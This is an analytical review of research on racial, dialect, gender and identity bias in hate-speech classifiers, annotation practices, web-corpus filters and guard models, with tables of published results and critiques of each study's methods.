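Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) ran a similar test on five datasets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They used the two above, one by Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, a partly relabelled version by Waseem, and a harassment dataset by Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each dataset, then applied each classifier to repeated samples from 1.1 million tweets by users whose language was mostly "black-aligned" and 14.5 million by users whose language was mostly "white-aligned". The table shows how often each classifier assigned the main negative labels.

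| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

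Only one label was applied more often to white-aligned tweets than to black-aligned ones. The Waseem and Hovy classifier labeled 0.3% of white-aligned and 0.1% of black-aligned tweets racist, though most of its racist training examples were anti-Muslim. Waseem chose feminist and anti-racism activists as annotators for their expertise, but the classifier trained on their labels still labeled black-aligned tweets sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

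These figures are not error rates, because nobody knows how many tweets in either collection are abusive, and the true rates may differ. Davidson and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a real difference, while Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. Dialect is also only a proxy for race, and the method is partly circular. The dialect model sorts tweets by their vocabulary, so a swear word that is more common in Black neighbourhoods can both place a tweet in the black-aligned collection and cause the classifier to label it abusive.

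The survey data largely resolve the concern about proxies, because a gap remains when authors state their own race. That gap is smaller than the one between inferred dialects, which may be because many African American users write a lot of their tweets in Standard American English. The dialect model may also exaggerate the difference by selecting for swear words. But the survey data can't show whether the two groups post abuse at the same rate.

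Davidson and colleagues tried to answer that by comparing only tweets that contain the same word. They chose the "-a" form of the n-word, which appears in 2.25% of black-aligned and 0.15% of white-aligned tweets, and "bitch", which appears in 1.7% and 0.5%. Their results are more mixed than their conclusion that the disparities tend to persist but are usually smaller. Among tweets with the n-word, the Davidson classifier called 57.8% of black-aligned and 64.5% of white-aligned tweets hate speech, and the Founta classifier called 91.2% and 93.0% hateful. Among tweets with "bitch", the Founta classifier called a larger share of black-aligned tweets hateful (7.4% against 2.7%) but a slightly smaller share abusive (92.5% against 96.8%), so it flagged nearly all the tweets in both groups.

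Much of the original gap therefore seems to come from how often certain words occur in each collection, and the classifier seems to treat the same word similarly in both. If the n-word figures hold generally, that word alone would explain about 1.9 of the 5.0 percentage points between the two groups' "hateful" rates in the Founta classifier. This doesn't excuse the classifier, because African Americans typically use the word innocuously, and a program that flags nine in ten uses of it will mostly flag them.

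### The same tweet with more context

An experiment that used the same tweets in every condition provides a stronger reply to the objection. Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets and asked workers on Mechanical Turk whether each was offensive to them, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One set of workers saw only the tweet. A second also saw the tweet's inferred dialect, and a third saw a note giving the author's likely racial group based on that dialect, such as Black or African American. Each tweet got five ratings in each condition. The table shows the answers for AAE tweets, with "maybe" counted as a half in the mean.

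| Could it offend anyone? | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| With dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
| With likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |

When workers rated whether a tweet offended them personally, the mean rating fell from 0.33 to 0.25 if they were told the author's likely race. Telling them the tweet's dialect produced a smaller drop that was not statistically significant.

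A difference in how much abuse each group posts cannot explain these results, because every set of workers rated the same tweets. But besides a fact about the author, workers in the second and third conditions were told that certain words, including the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Some workers may have been following that hint, or trying not to seem prejudiced, a possibility the researchers mention. About three-quarters of the workers were white. The experiment shows that annotators' labels depend on what they know about the speaker and that better instructions can change them, but not how many of the original labels were wrong. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* describes the next step, relabelling AAE tweets and retraining.

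### Who does the labelling

If context changes an annotator's answers, the annotator's background might too. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their beliefs. Five of the posts were in AAE, five expressed prejudice against Black people and five contained swear words. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post, which is closer to how researchers build a dataset.

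Beliefs mattered most for the anti-Black posts. One questionnaire measured denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities, and the higher people scored on it, the less racist they found these posts (a correlation of −0.57). Higher scorers found the AAE posts slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings, compared with about a third for the anti-Black posts. No belief or identity predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. In the second study, where AAE posts could also contain vulgar words, conservative participants did rate them as more offensive and more racist.

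Black and white participants did not differ in how offensive they found AAE posts, although the researchers had expected them to. Only 13% of the 641 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, hiring more Black annotators may reduce over-flagging of AAE less than hoped. Screening out annotators who don't recognise racism looks more useful, but for the opposite problem of classifiers missing abuse.

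The same study compared the ratings with Perspective's scores, in a part that Sap and colleagues call a pilot. On AAE posts, the scores correlated slightly more with white participants' ratings of racism than with Black participants'. On anti-Black posts, they correlated more with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). Neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

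Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) ran a larger experiment in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, recruiting three pools of American raters by identity: people who identify as African American, people who identify as LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who identify as neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 Civil Comments posts. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of these posts for mentioning one of the two groups.

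The control pool's average rating differed from the LGBTQ pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about one comment in eight, and it differed that much from the African American pool's equally often. The disagreements went in both directions about equally. Four of five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control raters, marked as toxic a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. These differences nearly cancel out in averages over thousands of comments. Overall, the African American pool was no more or less likely than the control pool to call a comment toxic, and the LGBTQ pool was only slightly more likely to.

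Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT classifier on each pool's labels and tested it on template sentences. They measured BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless sentences with an identity term get higher toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it. Compared with the control pool's model, the African American pool's model did better on "Muslim" but worse on "gay" and "queer". The LGBTQ pool's model did better than the control on all three terms and on "homosexual", though only slightly on "gay". For "queer", the LGBTQ pool's model scored 0.90 and the African American pool's model 0.56. This suggests that experiencing one kind of prejudice doesn't make someone an expert on another, but with only one model per pool, some of these differences could be due to chance.

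The choice of test labels also matters. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's model had the highest AUC (0.792, against 0.746 for the control pool and 0.709 for the African American pool), but on the original Civil Comments test data it had the lowest, at 0.869. Ordinary crowdworkers labelled the Civil Comments data, so a model trained on another group's labels scores lower where the two groups disagree, even if the crowdworkers are mistaken.

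The experiment's screening may have excluded the people whose views differed most, because raters had to give the expected answer to at least 75% of the screening questions to join a pool. The researchers also chose comments by the groups mentioned in them, not by dialect, so the results provide little evidence of how AAE speakers would label AAE.

### Choosing the text before anyone labels it

Even perfect labels can mislead a model if the text is badly selected. Abuse is rare on Twitter, between 0.1% and 3% of tweets depending on the type, by the Founta team's estimate, so a random sample would contain very little of it. Most dataset builders therefore search for keywords. Davidson and colleagues built their 2017 dataset by searching for terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech, and annotators marked 83% of the tweets as hateful or offensive. The researchers explain that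 this search over-represented AAE because some terms common in AAE turned up far more often than the rest of the lexicon.

The lexicon also contains words with innocent meanings. In a model that Sap and colleagues trained on this dataset, "charlie", "bird" and "yankees" counted as evidence against hate speech. Suppose one search term brings in 100 AAE tweets, 80 of them offensive, and "yankees" brings in 100 tweets about baseball in Standard American English, five of them offensive. Even if every label were right, dialect would predict offensiveness in the dataset, whatever the rates on Twitter as a whole. Annotators never see harmless AAE tweets that contain no search term. The Waseem and Hovy dataset has an even narrower base, since one user posted 99% of its racist tweets and two users posted 70% of its sexist ones.

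A similar selection happens earlier, when developers filter the web text used to train language models, including those on which most current classifiers are built. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a collection from which Google researchers had removed every page containing a word on a blocklist. Another company had compiled the list to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The filter removed 42% of documents classed as AAE and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as white-aligned English. It was more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. In small samples of the removed pages, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

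The 42% figure is less reliable than it looks because it depends on a dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues built for tweets. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested the model on web pages by having three native speakers of AAE read documents from C4 that it had classed as AAE. The readers found features of AAE in 44.7% of the documents to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. About half of the documents that did contain AAE features seemed unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, and some were corporate social media posts imitating the dialect.

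This also weakens the finding Deas and colleagues are likely to be cited for, that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove AAE than white-aligned web text. They picked the AAE documents for that test by requiring a probability of at least 0.8, the range in which the speakers had found the fewest real examples. Their evidence that AAE is scarce is stronger. Even with false matches included, the model classed at most 0.18% of documents as AAE in any of the 12 collections they studied, and 0.007% in one widely used collection.

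For people mentioned in the text, the direction of the bias depends on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven filters to web pages that mention people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. The C4 blocklist removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Filters that compare a page with "high-quality" writing removed far more text and a larger share of the mentions of men. The strictest removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Perspective removed between 0.11% and 0.13% of mentions of every group. The conclusion that filtering hurts women most holds for the word lists and toxicity classifiers, which remove little text, but not for the quality filters.

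The 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues extends this work to guard models. Besides the gap for transgender people described earlier, it found that all three guard models flagged sentences mentioning women more often than those mentioning men. Llama Guard flagged 30.1% of sentences mentioning women and 19.4% of those mentioning men. The corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.3% for MD-Judge, and 56.5% and 42.1% for Qwen3Guard. In the most extreme case, Llama Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

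The researchers describe this as the erasure of marginalised groups, but the way they selected sentences could also explain it. Every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one filter, often the C4 blocklist, which consists largely of sexual vocabulary. That list had flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, 76.8% of those about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. The guard models may therefore have been reacting to sexual content that was more common in some groups' sentences. The other filters did not show this pattern. A list of slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and two trained classifiers flagged both at similar rates.

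Human judgement gives the audit's claim some support. The two annotators would also have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the filters flagged, though their sample deliberately over-represented disagreements between systems. However, the researchers had asked them to weigh the downsides of keeping each sentence against those of losing it, so a vote to keep a sentence doesn't mean it was harmless. The filters also let through text that may be abusive. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter flagged, MD-Judge put 2,948 in its category for toxic content and harmful portrayals of groups.

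Outsiders can run such audits only on filters that developers publish. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports on language models and found that disclosure had declined. Google's report on its Gemma models, for example, has only a few general sentences on filtering harmful text.

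## The view that classifiers judge wording instead of function

A classifier could learn from fair labels and a balanced mix of groups and still misjudge people if it responds to a text's wording instead of its function. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that over-flagging and under-protection both come from this mistake. A system that links harm to certain words will flag harmless text that contains them, such as friendly swearing, and miss harmful text that doesn't, such as a polite request to keep a conversation secret.

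Sabadin and colleagues sort the published evidence into seven kinds of failure. Three mostly cause over-flagging: treating dialect as a sign of harm, treating identity terms as a sign of harm, and mistaking a group's in-jokes for attacks. Another three mostly cause missed harm and involve languages with little training data, text that mixes languages or scripts, and harmful behaviour with no distinctive vocabulary. The seventh, annotators' own beliefs, can cause both errors.

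A simpler explanation is that classifiers need more data. Sabadin and colleagues reply that English has more training data than any other language, yet classifiers still penalise African American English (AAE). But a dialect can be scarce even when its parent language is not, and Deas and colleagues found almost no AAE in the web collections they studied, which weakens the reply.

The argument is useful in practice because making a classifier less sensitive, so that it stops over-flagging a dialect, may also make it miss more of the abuse aimed at that dialect's speakers. Engineers who reduce either error therefore have to measure the other as well.

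Sabadin and colleagues use "function" to mean an act, such as threatening someone or cutting them off from their family. Their clearest example is the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a typical step in grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old but harmless when it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. No classifier that sees only the message can tell the two apart, however well it has learned. A classifier would also need to know who is writing to whom and what they said before, and Sabadin and colleagues accept that this exposes more private conversation to analysis.

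All three authors have a commercial interest in this argument. Gabriel Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq AB, Nicola Harding is its co-founder and chief scientific officer, and Sarah Kingston, of the University of Lancashire, is a senior advisor. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *New partnership aims to boost early detection of online grooming* (2026), the Swedish company sells tools to platforms that track how conversations develop to detect grooming, coercive control, fraud and other harms. The paper discloses these interests and tests no Tuteliq product, but it recommends the approach that Tuteliq sells, so its measurements deserve more weight than its predictions.

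### Sentences that share words but not purpose

The main tool for testing this view is *HateCheck*, a set of English sentences that Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote for the purpose. They based its 29 tests, 18 of hateful content and 11 of harmless content, on earlier research and on interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Each harmless sentence differs as little as possible from a hateful one, as "I love immigrants" does from "I hate immigrants".

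The researchers left out anything whose label depends on opinion, such as jokes. Five annotators checked every sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers dropped the sentence and all others made from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences.

They then tested two BERT models, one trained on the Davidson dataset and one on the Founta dataset, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the share of sentences that each classifier flagged as hateful.

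| Type of sentence | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, with a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Harmless, with a reclaimed slur | 60.5% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 81.5% |
| Hateful, with swearing | 82.9% | 72.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Harmless, with swearing | 1.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Harmless, quoting hate to condemn it | 73.4% | 67.1% | 84.4% | 20.2% |
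| Harmless, negating a hateful statement | 87.2% | 88.0% | 96.2% | 3.8% |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group use among themselves, with pride or affection. Every classifier flagged most of these uses, and each flagged them at least as often as hateful uses of slurs. The choice of slurs in each set may partly explain this. Three of the four classifiers also flagged most sentences that condemned hate by quoting it. The fourth, SiftNinja, seldom did, but it missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

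The way classifiers handle swearing is a counterexample to the claim that they only match words. The BERT models and Perspective flagged most hateful sentences that contained swearing, but almost no harmless sentences that did. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of harmless swearing but few slurs used in solidarity. That is plausible, but it puts the fault in the data, as the second view of the cause does.

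Results for individual slurs support the same conclusion. The BERT model trained on the Davidson data accepted 17 of 19 reclaimed uses of the n-word but none of "queer". The BERT model trained on the Founta data accepted no reclaimed uses of the n-word but 11 of 15 of "queer". Both models have the same design, so the difference came from their training data. Röttger and colleagues add that their tests reveal weaknesses but give only indirect evidence of causes. A classifier that judges by wording may have learned to do so from its training examples.

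### When readers cannot see the speaker

Real posts show the same problem. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than those of white nationalists. Linguists describe a practice called mock impoliteness, in which LGBTQ people trade insults to cope with hostility, but Perspective scored the insults without that context. The result also reflects Perspective's definition of "toxic", which meant rude or disrespectful, because a white nationalist can argue politely. A site that used the scores to find hatred would still have wrongly flagged some drag queens and missed some white nationalists.

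People who use reclaimed slurs may not agree on which uses are reclaimed. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026) reports judgments of 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and "bitch". Between six and nine members of the relevant community judged each set, and they agreed so little that the paper treats disagreement as its main finding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on whether a use was reclaimed was 0.21 for "bitch", 0.10 for the anti-gay slur and −0.03 for the n-word. Two annotators read a tweet about a "lemonade moment" in opposite ways because only one recognised a reference to Beyoncé.

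The annotators also said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post, first assuming that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not. For posts with the n-word, Perspective's score differed from the share of annotators who wanted the post reported by 0.42 on average under the first assumption and by 0.14 under the second. Perspective thus scored these posts as if every author were an outsider, and none scored below 0.40. For the anti-gay slur, the two averages were almost the same (0.31 and 0.30). The annotators were few and all recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the difference for the n-word.

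This supports the claim that Perspective reacts to the word, but it also limits what the proposed fix can achieve. If members of the group the slur targets cannot agree on a post without knowing who wrote it, the text alone may not be enough to determine the post's function.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, gave the same posts to four general-purpose language models and four moderation systems, mostly from around 2024. They compared the answers with the annotators' majority vote, using a statistic on which 0 means chance agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the n-word, the best score was 0.04 and the rest were negative or zero. Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language that Black communities have reclaimed. However, a majority vote among annotators who agree no better than chance is a poor standard, which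 even an excellent system might not match. The results for one guard model, WildGuard, are easier to interpret because it flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one, and so drew almost no distinction between them. Its developers built it mainly for conversations with chatbots, which may partly explain this.

Explaining reclamation in the prompt had mixed effects. When Chance and Chang added to the prompt for ShieldGemma, a guard model, that reclaimed language does not break its policy, the estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The drop was about twice as large for reclaimed uses, where it was warranted, although they describe it as uniform. For two of the general-purpose models, Llama 3 and WildChat, adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use caused more wrong changes than right ones. The models that could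 explain their answers used many words from the definitions, whichever answer they gave.

### Five systems in eleven languages

Sabadin and colleagues tested the wording claim more broadly on five openly available systems: a list of offensive words, a multilingual toxicity classifier and three guard models (PolyGuard and a small and a larger version of Qwen3Guard). The English sentences came from HateCheck, and those in ten other languages came from *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which follows the same design. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent, so the test covers them only in English.

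For each language, the researchers compared two sets of sentences. One had about 900 harmless sentences that share wording with hate, including quoted hate, negated hate and swearing. The other had about 140 hateful statements with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, such as "[group] belong in a zoo". The researchers tested the guard models on all the hateful statements and, in most languages, on a sample of about 420 harmless sentences.

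The main measure is AUC, here for ranking hateful statements above harmless sentences. The researchers compared it with the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers who had labelled the same sentences:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-\mathrm{FPR}) + (1-\mathrm{FNR})\right]$$

AUC equals balanced accuracy for yes-or-no answers, so the comparison is fair to people. It favours the systems, though, because AUC does not penalise a badly placed threshold. The table covers six of the eleven languages. The word list produces no score, so its column shows balanced accuracy.

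| Language | Native speakers | PolyGuard | Qwen3Guard, larger | Qwen3Guard, small | Toxicity classifier | Word list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Dutch | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Polish | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Arabic | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
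| Hindi in Latin script | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

In 51 of the 55 pairs of system and language, the system did reliably worse than native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were the guard models in French, where native speakers set a low standard by calling 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth was PolyGuard in Dutch. The English standard was unusually high because HateCheck had dropped sentences its annotators disagreed on, but systems also fell short in 46 of the 50 pairs in other languages.

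Sabadin and colleagues conclude that all five systems judge sentences largely by their form. That fits the word list and the toxicity classifier, which did little better than guessing, but it fits the larger guard models less well. The test's slurs, swearing and quoted insults appear in the harmless sentences, so a system that relied on such words should score around 0.5 or lower. In nine languages, the two larger guard models scored between 0.77 and 0.87. Reacting to identity terms, which some of the harmless sentences lack, may have raised their scores, but they were probably also detecting much of the sentences' function.

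Their remaining shortfall may come from a poor understanding of Arabic or from a policy that treats any repeated insult as unsafe. All three guard models were also designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not social media posts. PolyGuard flagged 60.7% of the harmless English sentences and missed only 0.7% of the hateful ones, but its AUC was 0.87, so a higher threshold would also have reduced its over-flagging.

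In the same figures, gains were larger for languages that the systems already handled well. From the small Qwen3Guard to the larger one, average AUC in nine languages rose from 0.65 to about 0.81, but it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. The AUC difference between the best- and worst-served languages grew from 0.20 to 0.29, and for PolyGuard it was 0.33. At its normal setting, the larger Qwen3Guard missed more hate in Arabic than the small one (63% against 50%) because it flagged less Arabic text, both hateful and non-hateful.

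This is a good reason to distrust averages, but the pattern may not hold for the strongest models of 2026. Only the two Qwen3Guard models can be compared directly by size, and the larger has just 8 billion parameters. A classifier can also work on Hindi in Latin script, since the toxicity classifier got its best AUC there.

There is less support for the claim that over-flagging and missed hate tend to affect the same communities. The word list flagged 52.7% of harmless English sentences and missed 60.7% of the hateful ones. In Arabic, it flagged 4.3% of harmless sentences and missed all the hateful ones. Across the eleven languages, the word list missed less hate where it flagged more harmless sentences (correlation −0.91). The toxicity classifier showed the same trade-off (−0.73). Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese, so a single threshold of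 0.5 was lax in French and strict in Portuguese.

Only PolyGuard seemed to concentrate both errors on one language. Leaving Hindi aside, both of its error rates were highest in Arabic, where it missed 15.9% of hate and flagged 69.0% of harmless sentences. Sabadin and colleagues rightly check such differences against chance, because some language will come last even if a system serves all of them equally. PolyGuard's over-flagging varied by 12.3 points across languages, and chance alone would produce about 12.6. Its high miss rate in Arabic is probably real, but its extra over-flagging there may be noise.

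Sabadin and colleagues also predict that a system that judges function would separate harm from its harmless look-alikes about as well as native speakers in every language it serves. Among systems that do this well, they expect those that judge function to vary less from language to language than those that rely on form. They tested neither prediction on a function-based system, and the five systems' failure to match native speakers does not show that another kind of system would succeed. A proper test would need paired examples of grooming, coercion and scams in many languages, and the researchers know of no public collection. Much of their evidence for treating such behaviour as universal comes from English chat logs between offenders and adults posing as children.

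### When only the group changes

Wang and Song's identity swaps check the wording claim from another direction, because only the group changes and the rest of the sentence stays the same. Of their 421 HateCheck templates, 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. Each group's excess error is

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left(e_{tg} - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{h \ne g} e_{th}\right)$$

where $T$ is the set of hateful or harmless templates and $e_{tg}$ is 1 if the model misjudges template $t$ when it names group $g$, and 0 otherwise. A hateful sentence that a model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women. One that it misses for all seven groups adds nothing.

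All four language models had balanced accuracies between 0.953 and 0.966 on the full set of HateCheck sentences, compared with about 0.69 for Perspective in 2020. HateCheck has been public for years and may have been in the models' training data, but most of the old confusion between wording and purpose is gone on these simple sentences.

The remaining false positives partly support the wording view. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people (10.4%) and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. On templates that exist for all seven groups, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points, and the margin of error barely excludes zero. Wang and Song therefore agree with Sabadin and colleagues that in-group uses of a slur are a major source of over-flagging.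 Another model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate to condemn it, at about the same rate for every group.

This view explains the missed hate less well. Hy4 Preview missed roughly one in ten hateful statements about women but only one or two in a hundred of the same statements about other groups, which accounts for the 8.3-point gap reported earlier. A model that relied only on the surrounding words would have flagged all seven versions of a statement or none.

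The problem already appeared in the original HateCheck study, where the BERT model trained on the Davidson data correctly classified 34.9% of the template sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each other group. But some models vary little between groups. Perspective scored about 80% for every group in 2020, and MiniMax's answer changed with the group named in only 0.9% of the hateful templates, compared with 10.5% for Hy4.

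Defenders of the wording view could reply that an identity term is itself a word. Perhaps "trans people" raises a sentence's hatefulness score and "women" does not, because women appear in so many ordinary contexts in the training data. If so, classifiers should also flag harmless sentences about trans people more often than harmless ones about women. Wang and Song found little sign of this, but the models made so few errors on these sentences that a modest shift in scores could have gone unnoticed.

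The models' stated reasons suggest a different problem. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of an individual, but called the same sentence about trans people hostility to a group. For 30 templates, Hy4 missed the version about women but not all the others, and 22 of these showed this contrast. These are judgements about function, and they changed with the group. However, a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, and Wang and Song sorted the reasons by searching for set phrases.

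Some of the sentences may also mean slightly different things. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group, so a threat to murder "that woman" could plausibly be personal. This doesn't justify accepting "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. The models were also inconsistent about personal abuse. They sometimes accepted it when it was aimed at a woman, but all four flagged sentences such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech, although these name no group and HateCheck labels them harmless.

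Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics, to the prompt. Excess misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek Flash. Both drops are within the margin of error, so the definition may have helped a little, but it did not eliminate the excess. The definition's wording did affect the results for immigrants. It does not list immigration status, and Hy4's excess misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In some of the new misses, Hy4's output included the explanation that immigrants were not on the list.

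Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that judging behaviour would not by itself remove annotators' bias, because someone still has to decide what counts as a behaviour. Hy4's answers suggest that a model can introduce the same kind of bias when it makes that decision. A moderation system that judges messages by what they do would therefore still need to be tested with identity swaps.

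## Is dialect penalised as such, or only as unfamiliar text?

Harmless text in AAE could get a high toxicity score for two reasons. A classifier trained mostly on SAE may handle any unusual text badly, whether it contains dialect or typos. Or it may have learned to associate particular dialect features, such as "finna" (about to) or "sittin'", with toxicity.

The right repair depends on why classifiers misjudge dialect. If they make errors on any unusual text, training them to handle typos should also help with dialect. But if they have learned to associate dialect features with a particular label, they could handle typos well and still flag "finna". Researchers distinguish these explanations by comparing how classifiers treat dialect and non-dialect text that is about as unusual.

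### Dialect compared with typos

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim ran this comparison on filters that screen prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate each of 4,616 SAE prompts (2,400 harmless and 2,216 toxic) into AAE, Chicano English, Colloquial Singaporean English, Indian English and Jamaican English. As a control, they added typos to the SAE prompts.

The typos had to change a prompt about as much as the dialect did. The researchers measured this with CLIP, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of prompt $x$, the similarity of two prompts is

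$$\mathrm{sim}(x, x') = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(x')\|}$$

which is 1 for identical texts. A program replaced, deleted or swapped random letters in each SAE prompt, adjusting the number of typos until the result was about as similar to the original as the dialect version was. The researchers averaged the results over five sets of random typos.

The clearest results come from NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022, which wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless prompts in SAE. The last two columns show the percentage-point change from that figure.

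| Variety | Similarity to SAE | FPR | Change with dialect | Change with matched typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 0.69 | 32.37% | +16.79 | +0.03 |
| Chicano English | 0.61 | 43.75% | +28.17 | −0.12 |
| Singaporean English | 0.74 | 21.29% | +5.71 | +0.41 |
| Indian English | 0.75 | 15.70% | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| Jamaican English | 0.67 | 8.04% | −7.54 | −0.14 |

Typos barely changed the FPR. A prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in SAE, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in AAE.

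The table also contains evidence, independent of the typo results, against the unfamiliarity explanation. AAE and Jamaican English are about equally far from SAE, but the FPR doubled for AAE and halved for Jamaican English. The same is true of the distances for Indian and Singaporean English, but the FPR clearly rose only for Singaporean English.

NSFW-T was more lenient towards harmless prompts in Jamaican English, so the researchers' conclusion that the filters wrongly attribute toxicity to the features of marginalised dialects is too broad. NSFW-T may instead react to features that the AAE and Chicano translations share. The published examples of both contain "lil", "and stuff" and words like "sittin", which are also common in casual American English.

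The near-zero gap for Indian English is weak evidence that the filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar, although the researchers also cite it for this. By their own description, Indian English keeps the grammar of SAE and differs mainly in vocabulary and pronunciation.

### Other filters give different answers

LatentGuard, a filter from 2024, fits the unfamiliarity explanation better. It wrongly flagged 3.79% of harmless prompts in SAE, and matched typos raised that rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points. For AAE, the dialect added 4.29 points and the matched typos added 3.09, so typos alone could account for almost three-quarters of the rise. *Not Safe for All* calls the effect of typos negligible, which is true of NSFW-T's false positives but not of LatentGuard's.

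LatentGuard flagged 37.3% of toxic prompts in Standard American English and 52.4% in African American English. Matched typos lowered the share, so typos can't explain the increase.

OpenAI's moderation service flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts in any variety of English. It caught 30.0% of toxic prompts in SAE, but only 26.9% in AAE and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Typos matched to AAE lowered detection by 1.2 points, compared with 3.1 for the dialect itself. Typos matched to Jamaican English lowered it by 2.8 points, compared with 4.6 for the dialect. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain a good part of the drop in detection, but probably not all of it. The service also caught a smaller share of toxic prompts in Bavarian than in Standard German (24.1% against 31.9%), though there was no typo control for German.

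The overall catch rate may be low because more than a third of the "toxic" prompts concern cartoon characters, logos or politics, which a general moderation service is not necessarily designed to block.

The strongest evidence that a filter penalises dialect as such comes from the oldest of the three filters. Because the filters differ in design, purpose and threshold, we can't tell from their results whether newer filters have fixed the problem.

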